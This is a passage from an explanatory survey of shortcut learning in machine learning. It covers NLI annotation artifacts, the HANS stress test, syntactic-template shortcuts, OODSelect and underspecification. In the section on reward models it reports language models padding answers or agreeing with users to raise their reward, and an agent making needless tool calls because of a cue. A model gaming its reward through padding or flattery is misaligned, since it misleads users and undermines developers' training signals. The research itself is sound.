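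Every remedy has settings that the developer must choose, usually by comparing networks on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in their validation set equally between the two backgrounds. They say that this made the comparison more stable, and that choosing settings would probably be harder with a typical validation set.

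Delzer and Bender tested the harder case, using small datasets with a very strong correlation and keeping the same correlation in the validation data. The smallest groups then had so few validation examples that choosing settings and comparing models became unreliable.

The Waterbirds validation set was 20% of the available images. If it had had the same mix as the training set, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land. Suppose that one network classifies 85% of such birds correctly and another 75%. If each were tested on its own set of 14 images, the worse network would score at least as well as the better one about a third of the time. A developer who compares dozens of settings is likely to pick one that did well on those images by luck.

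The problem is the number of examples, so better group labels would not solve it. Such labels can also be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by sorting images according to which parts influenced the network's answer, but the method worked poorly with complicated features and very small groups.

### The limits of a single planted cue

The researchers chose the strength of the correlation, as Hu and colleagues did in their test with celebrity faces, so the worst-group accuracy of about 60% does not estimate how often a network would fail on real wildlife photographs.

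A developer who removes the planted cue may overlook others. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, most of them tinted blue and a few tinted green. The tint was not correlated with the label, but accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were green. The researchers traced the drop to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. Grouping the pictures by tint and label would not have revealed this correlation.

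The researchers could also easily separate the bird from the background, because they could paste any bird onto any scene. Nobody can do the same with a tumour slide, where a BRAF mutation and microsatellite instability may affect the same tissue. The Waterbirds test images come from the same two photograph collections as the training images, so a high worst-group score is not external validation. The chest X-ray models that treated patient groups more equally in Boston often failed to do so at other hospitals.

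## Wording cues in language models

Language models can rely on wording that happens to correlate with the right answer. Researchers first studied this in datasets of sentence pairs, where the writers' habits revealed the labels. Later studies found similar shortcuts in question-answering models, and in the reward models and reinforcement learning used to train language models. Larger models rely less on some of the cues studied earlier, but size alone has not removed the problem.

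### Judging a sentence pair from one sentence

In natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build large datasets such as SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), researchers showed paid online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

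In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, but showed it only the hypothesis. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which would have scored 34% to 35%. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets. Researchers call this kind of test a partial-input baseline, because the model sees only part of what it should need. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten NLI datasets that year and beat the most common label on six, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019).

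The clues came from how the workers saved effort. For an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or reason that the premise didn't mention. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example of an entailed sentence turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

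Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into the examples that their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model used the same clues as the classifier. It evidently used the premise as well, because the clues point to the wrong label in the hard examples, and a model that used only them would have scored close to zero there.

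Deleting the easy examples could create new wording cues. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Sentences built to defeat word overlap

Workers also made entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With equal numbers of each label, a model that answers "entailment" for these hypotheses would be right on about 96% of them.

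McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a stress test for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The first assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, the second any unbroken run of its words, and the third any complete grammatical unit within it. The table gives a pair that each shortcut gets wrong, and the number of MNLI training examples that agree or conflict with it. (Each row's counts include those of the rows below.)

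| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Agree | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 examples that conflict with the word-overlap shortcut do little to train a model out of it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could learn to label those "contradiction" and keep using the shortcut for everything else.

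The test set, called HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. All four were almost always right when the shortcut was right, but when it was wrong they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on word overlap, but it scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object.

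Difficulty doesn't explain the result, although the sentences are harder than those in MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, and online workers averaged 76%. The online workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), whereas the models' errors were almost all in one of these two categories.

The researchers then added 30,000 new examples of the same kinds to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. After retraining, the models did very well on HANS, except for one that ignores word order and so could not solve some of the pairs. BERT's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test hardly changed (84.1% before and 84.4% after), so a developer who looked only at that test could not have told which version relied on the shortcut.

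This repair worked less reliably on kinds of sentence that the new examples left out. BERT handled some of them well but scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis. The new examples did include many passive sentences that don't entail it, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

Grammar alone can also be a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies syntactic templates, common sequences of parts of speech such as "adverb, verb, name, verb". If training questions about geography usually follow one template and questions about food another, a model may learn to identify the subject from the template instead of the meaning of the words.

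To test this, the researchers reworded prompts to separate grammar from meaning. They used five versions: the exact training wording, synonyms, antonyms, random words with the same parts of speech (which they call "disfluent"), and a paraphrase with different grammar. "Where is Paris undefined?" has the same template as "Where is Paris located?" but no sensible answer, so a model that answers "France" may be responding to the template and the name "Paris". That answer alone is weak evidence, though, since a person might also assume the question contained a mistake and reply "France" to be helpful.

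Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested the same facts in templates from other subject areas. They trained OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact had its own template. The template linking a place to its country, for instance, said that the place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. The table shows how often the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) answered correctly.

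| Rewording | Example | Usual template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The examples illustrate the rewordings and are not sentences from this experiment. The model's accuracy was the same with antonyms as with synonyms, but fell by more than half when the exact wording came from another area. The smaller models had a similar drop, from 0.93 to 0.42 with 1 billion parameters and from 0.92 to 0.51 with 7 billion. On paraphrases of the usual template, though, accuracy rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.75 to 0.84.

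These results show that a model can learn to link a template with a subject area, but this habit was more reasonable than the results make it look. The researchers deliberately wrote every training sentence to express only a vague association, so the template was the main clue to what kind of fact should complete the sentence. In one test, they put "United Kingdom" in the template for countries and expected "London", but the model answered "England", which reasonably completes a sentence that mentions only a fundamental association.

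The antonym result is also less striking than it looks. In one antonym sentence, the subject is perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" from the answer, a double negative that arguably keeps the original meaning. The template influenced the model only when the words still made some sense. With random words, accuracy was only 0.13 even in the usual template, so answers like "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" were the exception.

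### Finished models and memorisation

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training prompts built from fixed templates. One task was to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and another was E-SNLI, a version of NLI. For each example, they treated a template as familiar if the model answered correctly when given its exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it didn't. The table shows accuracy after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

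| Model | Tweets, familiar | Tweets, unfamiliar | E-SNLI, familiar | E-SNLI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

Three of the four models did worse with unfamiliar templates, but the method makes some drop almost inevitable. If a model has failed with a template's exact wording, it will probably also do badly when a few words change. The samples also seem to have been tiny, since Llama-4-Maverick's four scores on tweets with familiar templates (0.33 for synonyms, 0.67 for antonyms, 0.83 for random words and 0.50 for paraphrases) are all multiples of one-sixth. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. Only OLMo-2 is known to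 have been trained on it.

A model might also answer a strange question correctly because it has memorised the answer. If a model had memorised that Paris goes with France, it would answer "France" whatever the wording and score well throughout the earlier table. OLMo-2 did not score well throughout. Llama-4-Maverick's scores on E-SNLI barely changed between templates, which the researchers interpret as memorisation. But a model's scores could also stay steady because it works out the task from the sentences and ignores the odd instruction.

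Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested the two explanations more directly. They removed every noun from NLI examples and measured how much of its accuracy above chance a model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full sentences − chance)

The researchers compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) found that hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on ANLI. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had an R of 70 on MNLI but 19 on ANLI. Its accuracy fell from 89% to roughly 73% on MNLI and from 62% to roughly 39% on ANLI, where guessing scores 33%. Six other large language models also kept much more of their accuracy on MNLI than on ANLI. The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers and had an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, although the researchers tested it on only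 400 items per task.

OLMo's public training text contains about 72% of the premises from the first two rounds of ANLI but only 21% of those from MNLI. If the models had recognised memorised text, they should have done better on ANLI, but they did better on MNLI. Within each dataset, they did no better on examples whose premise was in the training text than on the rest. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 4, and those 7 were not all in the same direction.

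Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new examples from text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have seen it. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on new examples written in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid its known clues. Removing function words such as "not", which carry many of the clues, reversed this advantage.

This is good evidence that memorised examples are not the main explanation, though the models could still have learned MNLI's clues from copies of the dataset. It is weaker evidence about how the models handle ordinary sentences. Without the nouns, a model has little other information, so it may rely on clues that it would ignore if it could read the full pair. HANS is more informative here because its sentences are complete and the clue conflicts with the meaning.

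### Reward models that prefer length or agreement

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, using the formula

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

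A reward model can give higher scores for any feature that is more common in the answers people chose. Suppose every answer is either short or long, and people choose the long one in 70% of the pairs that contain one of each. A reward model that detects only length fits these choices best if it scores long answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. People may have preferred the long answers because they were more complete, but the language model can get the extra 0.85 by padding its answers. It can also get a higher score by agreeing with the user, if the chosen answers in the training data usually agreed with the user.

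Training can then break the link between length and quality, because it rewards the language model for long answers whether or not they are good. The asthma rule would have failed in a similar way once doctors acted on it.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to correct several such shortcuts at once. Their method, PRISM, measures features of each answer, such as its length and the variety of its vocabulary, and asks GPT-4o to rate others, such as how much the answer flatters the user. In simplified form, the reward model minimises

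−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between the reward and each feature)

where σ is the S-shaped function in the preference formula. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when they differ, so the first term gives more influence to pairs that length or flattery can't decide. The effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For two equally long and equally flattering answers whose scores differ by 1, it raises the pair's influence on training by at most about 7%. The second term penalises any reward that rises or falls with one of the features.

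One feature on the list is helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o. This is an odd choice, because a good reward should go up when an answer is more helpful. The method treats every listed feature as a shortcut, so its results depend on how well the list is chosen.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 83.6 for ordinary training of a model of the same size and 87.0 for the best earlier correction. On the harder RM-Bench it had the highest average, 71.0, just ahead of 70.1 for the next model. But on that benchmark's hardest comparisons it scored 46.9, below both the 53.0 another model reached and the 50 expected from guessing between two answers, so some cue probably still made it prefer the worse answer. Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, which is encouraging but not surprising, since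 the training penalised such correlations.

### Agents that search because of a tag

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on a misleading cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent was a language model that could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In each experiment, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions, such as a tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between special markers. None of these cues made a search more useful.

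The researchers then added the same cue to mathematics problems. With the web-index tag, the agent searched on 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed the unnecessary searches. With the instruction about markers, however, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

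Adding code-like cues to the mathematics problems in training led to little extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy there stayed between 45% and 50%, while on factual questions it rose from about 45% to 75%. When the researchers put the code-like cues on the factual questions instead, unnecessary searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. A cue therefore seems to cause unnecessary tool use only if the agent has learned to use the tool and the cue somewhat resembles it. The researchers suggest that agents may become more vulnerable as they become more capable, but they base this on comparing one task the agent learned with one it didn't.

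They also varied the strength of the correlation for the instruction about markers. The table shows how much the cue raised the share of mathematics problems on which the agent searched, in percentage points. DeepMath is the harder collection that supplied the training problems.

| Share of cue-bearing training questions that were factual | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
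| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect was strong at 80% or more and close to zero at 70% or less. If other cues behave the same way, developers could prevent a shortcut by weakening a correlation without removing it. But each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps with one small model (7 billion parameters), and the researchers do not settle whether the threshold holds in other settings. Longer training might lower the threshold.

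To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. The agent earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 points for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the cue, and its accuracy on them stayed about the same or improved. However, the paper gives these results only for mathematics, where a search is never needed. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on this test, so the results don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

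### Whether size and variety remove the shortcuts

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the common claim that larger models trained on more varied data will overcome these problems. Without any examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 65.5% on HANS, Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored 73.7%, and Qwen3 with 235 billion scored 76.2%. Always answering "entailment" would score 50%. These models differ in more than size, but all three did far better than the models of 2019 on sentences where word overlap misleads. However, greater size does not guarantee better results. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models still answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples, nearly twice the correct share.

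Sun and colleagues then wrote sentence pairs in which several cues point towards "entailment" at once, including word overlap, a short hypothesis, a word like "might", and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. The table shows accuracy with three and five cues, compared with 33% for guessing.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
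|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

The researchers conclude that neither model size nor reasoning is a sensible way to deal with combined cues, but the low scores with five cues may have a simpler explanation. A third of the pairs are labeled "neutral" only because the premise names someone like Alex or Morgan, who could be a woman, and the hypothesis says "he". Many readers would accept that "he" means Alex. A model that always did so, and answered everything else correctly, would score 67%, not far above the best result in the table. This would also explain why reasoning improved GPT-5.1's score by 17 points with three cues but by only 1 point with five, since more reasoning would not settle a disagreement about what the label should be. Stronger models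 have come out since, so the scores may be out of date.

Comparisons within a model family give clearer evidence that size alone is not enough to prevent reliance on wording cues. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 were trained on the same data, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that they kept nearly the same share of their MNLI accuracy without nouns (68% and 70%). The larger OLMo-2 models learned to link templates with subject areas as readily as the smallest. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause confident, consistent errors that persist in larger models and escape standard methods for detecting false statements.

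The case for better data is stronger. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models that process both images and text. The benefit of scale shrank as the misleading cues became more complex, and the size and selection of the training data predicted a model's robustness more reliably than scale did. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 misleading patterns from real images. Training on varied artificial examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, which goes further than BERT's uneven improvement on new kinds of sentence. But their overall performance fell, perhaps because some of the cues they stopped using had been useful.

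More data will not help if it contains the same clues, as with the extra photographs of cows on grass. Developers increasingly use language models to write training examples, and this text has recurring patterns too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained a hypothesis-only version of BERT on SNLI, then tested it on sentence pairs written by GPT-4. The classifier scored 88% on GPT-4's pairs and 72% on SNLI, so labels could be predicted from GPT-4's sentences even more often than from those of the paid workers.

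## When good average results on new data hide failures

Several of the models described so far did well on held-out data and badly elsewhere. But across hundreds of models, those with better held-out scores usually do better on new data too, and some researchers take this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Later work has found large groups of new examples on which models with better held-out scores tend to do worse. Models with the same held-out score can also behave quite differently on new data.

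### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues measured the accuracy of more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, on held-out data from the training distribution and on data from a different distribution. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a second set of images collected in much the same way, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new images. For 162 satellite-image classifiers, it explained 98.4%, although the new images came from later years and each model was scored by its accuracy in the world region where it did worst. Several earlier benchmarks had shown the same pattern, according to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022).

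The line is straight only after a change of scale. The researchers converted each accuracy with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64, and so stretches the scale near the top. In the simplest case,

probit(new accuracy) = k × probit(original accuracy)

If k is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data gets about 82% on the new data, and a model with 95% gets about 88%. The better model stays ahead, so a developer who trusts the line can choose between models using held-out data alone. Training for longer, adding data from the same source or changing the model's settings moved models along the line but not off it.

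Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on the new data. On the optimistic view, this is evidence that models don't often gain accuracy from spurious correlations. If they did, the models that relied on them most would score highest on the original data and lowest on the new data.

Their own theory weakens this inference. It assumes that a distribution shift goes in a random direction, unrelated to what the models have learned. If an adversary who knew the models chose the direction, the relation could be far from linear. Swapping the two animals' backgrounds resembles an adversary's choice because it changes a feature that the models rely on.

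The line also fit some datasets poorly. In Camelyon17, the task is to tell whether small image patches from breast cancer slides contain tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. For animal photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, the line explained 88% of the variation among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among networks trained from scratch.

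### Datasets where the line slopes down

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for and found cases where better performance on the original data (in-distribution, or ID) went with worse performance on new data (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. They froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer ten times for each network, saving a version after each of ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

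For nearly all of the ten networks, accuracy at the original hospitals and at the new one moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. The differences in original accuracy were small, but the pattern became much clearer when the researchers added classifiers deliberately trained to rely on different features from one another.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed it. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot then showed only that classifiers with similar original accuracy had very different accuracy at the new hospital. Studies that keep only the models with the best original accuracy can miss it too, because they discard models that might have done better on new data.

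Four of five other datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent, including Waterbirds, where a downward trend is unsurprising because its makers planted a misleading background. Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often such cases occur. Their results establish that a developer can't assume an upward trend, but they don't show that downward trends are common.

### How OODSelect searches for a reversal

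Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that even a clear upward line can hide failures, because each point on it is an average over all the new examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the new examples on which models with higher original accuracy do worse:

1. Train many different models on the original data and measure their held-out accuracy.
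2. Run every model on every new example and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and search for the S examples that give the lowest correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the subset.
4. Measure that correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

The table shows an invented case with three models and ten new examples.

| New examples | Model A (70% on original data) | Model B (80%) | Model C (90%) |
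|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 and 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 and 6 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 7 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy on all ten | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy on 7 and 8 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

On all ten examples, new accuracy rises in step with original accuracy, so the correlation is 1. If S is 2, the search picks examples 7 and 8, where the correlation is −1. (The real method uses probit-scaled accuracies.)

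Here there are only 45 pairs to try. With tens of thousands of images, nobody could try every subset, so the researchers give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights in small steps to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and λ sets how strictly it does so. The search may not find the best subset, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

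### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task. The table gives the largest subset with an inverse relation, which they define as a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New data | Examples | Correlation, all | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
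| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

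The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say outliers do not change their conclusions. That is true of the X-rays, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so the evidence for a reversal there is weak.

The X-ray models learned from four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and the new images came from a fifth. In a subset of 50,000 new images (70% of the total), the correlation was −0.83. At 55,000 images it was −0.46 in the full list of results, although the paper gives −0.60 elsewhere. At 60,000 there was no correlation.

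Salaudeen and colleagues then examined which patients were in the subset. They report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart. One group of pleural conditions was present in 68% of the subset and 61% of the new data as a whole. The subset also differed significantly in its mix of sexes and races and in its share of patients with support devices.

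These prevalence figures are only indirect support, because they describe who is in the subset, not how accurate the models were for each condition. They are also puzzling, because the paper reports that 38% of all the new images show no abnormality. If 61% of all the new images show this one group of conditions, almost every abnormal image must show it. The percentages may refer to only some of the patients.

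A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy anyone loses. Suppose a better model gains 10 percentage points on 30% of new patients and loses 1 point on the other 70%, so its average accuracy rises by 2.3 points. The 70% could still show a strong negative correlation, even though their loss is small. If the loss were 4 points, the average would still rise by 0.2 points, but the harm would be more serious.

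Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, goes further in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the model with the best average results "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone do not establish this, because a correlation of −0.46 is a loose tendency among hundreds of models and doesn't identify the worst one. Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the upward line "is often" a product of averaging, but in the conference version they write that it "can be".

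### Chance, difficult examples and wrong labels

A search through so many subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, even in random data, so the researchers used 60% of their models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% to calculate the final correlations. In the invented table, if model A had been right about examples 7 and 8 by luck, another model with 70% original accuracy would be no more likely than the others to get them right. The reported correlations come from models that the search never used, so this kind of luck can't explain them. In random subsets of the same size, the correlation stayed positive, at about 0.85 for 50,000 X-rays.

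Models of similar design might still share quirks. When the researchers searched with some network families and tested with others, the negative correlation weakened but remained for the X-rays.

Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models but not the examples, so their study doesn't show that anybody could tell in advance whether a new patient belongs to the affected group. The subset of wildlife photographs has a plausible description, because the search tended to pick partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, and to leave out animals in the centre of a daylight picture. For other datasets, the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the subset apart, with poor results. One description of the everyday objects, for example, included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers accept that these descriptions are unreliable.

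To check whether OODSelect simply picks difficult examples, the researchers compared its subsets with the examples that most often fooled the models. For the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was 0, as it would be for examples 9 and 10 in the invented table, which every model gets wrong. For the 7,500 most misclassified, it was −0.44, so difficulty may contribute, but OODSelect's subset of the same size had a correlation of −0.98.

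Wrong labels are harder to dismiss as an explanation. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a model that judges the patient correctly is marked wrong. On such images, a model that is right about 90% of patients would score 10%, and one right about 70% would score 30%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, there would be about 3,600 such images, enough to fill the 1,000-image subset, which had a correlation of −0.93. They could not fill the 50,000-image subset, but they might make its correlation negative if all the models did about equally well on the other images in it.

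Another result from the study makes wrong labels less likely to be the main cause. The researchers also tested models that process both images and text, without training them on the original data. On the selected X-rays, the correlation across these models between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.94. If wrong labels were the main cause, they should have lowered the better models' scores here too. The comparison isn't decisive, because these models' training data may have included the public datasets.

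Errors in the training labels can also produce a downward line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With clean labels, accuracy on the original and new data rose together despite the spurious correlation. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, networks with higher accuracy on the original data tended to have lower accuracy on the new data. A downward line may therefore need both a misleading feature and a network that has memorised errors.

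Different cut-offs for answering "abnormal" could produce a reversal without any shortcut. If the models with higher original accuracy also answered "abnormal" more often, they would do worse on healthy patients, and those patients would form the kind of subset OODSelect searches for. This can't fully explain the X-ray result, because images with no abnormality make up about the same share of the subset (39%) as of the new data (38%).

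### Identical training with different random seeds

Models with the same design and training data can still behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained models that differed only in their random seed. If the data forced every good model to use a shortcut, these models should have shared the same fault, but their faults varied.

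Their medical experiments included a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies from the same pretrained network on the same photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for this difference gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with that camera would have to interpret a predicted risk differently depending on which copy it had received.

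In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and then trained each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. As a stress test, the researchers compared each model's scores for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its scores when "man" replaced "woman". The correlation between this difference and the share of women in each occupation in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

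Held-out performance barely helped identify the models that relied least on gender. Its rank correlation with the stress-test result was 0.21 on the first task and 0.08 on a second, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers also trained 100 models on MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. The models' held-out accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the HANS word-overlap test was 0.07.

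These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared good models with much worse ones, and over such a wide range a small scatter around the line hardly matters. A developer choosing between finished models is usually comparing ones with nearly equal accuracy. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image network, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, so the line is little help in choosing among those copies.

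When a model is underspecified, removing the shortcut need not reduce held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records and found that it relied partly on the time of day of blood tests. A version trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out patients. The hail forecasts and the asthma rule were different because the misleading pattern in each did help predict the recorded answers.

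### What one external validation can establish

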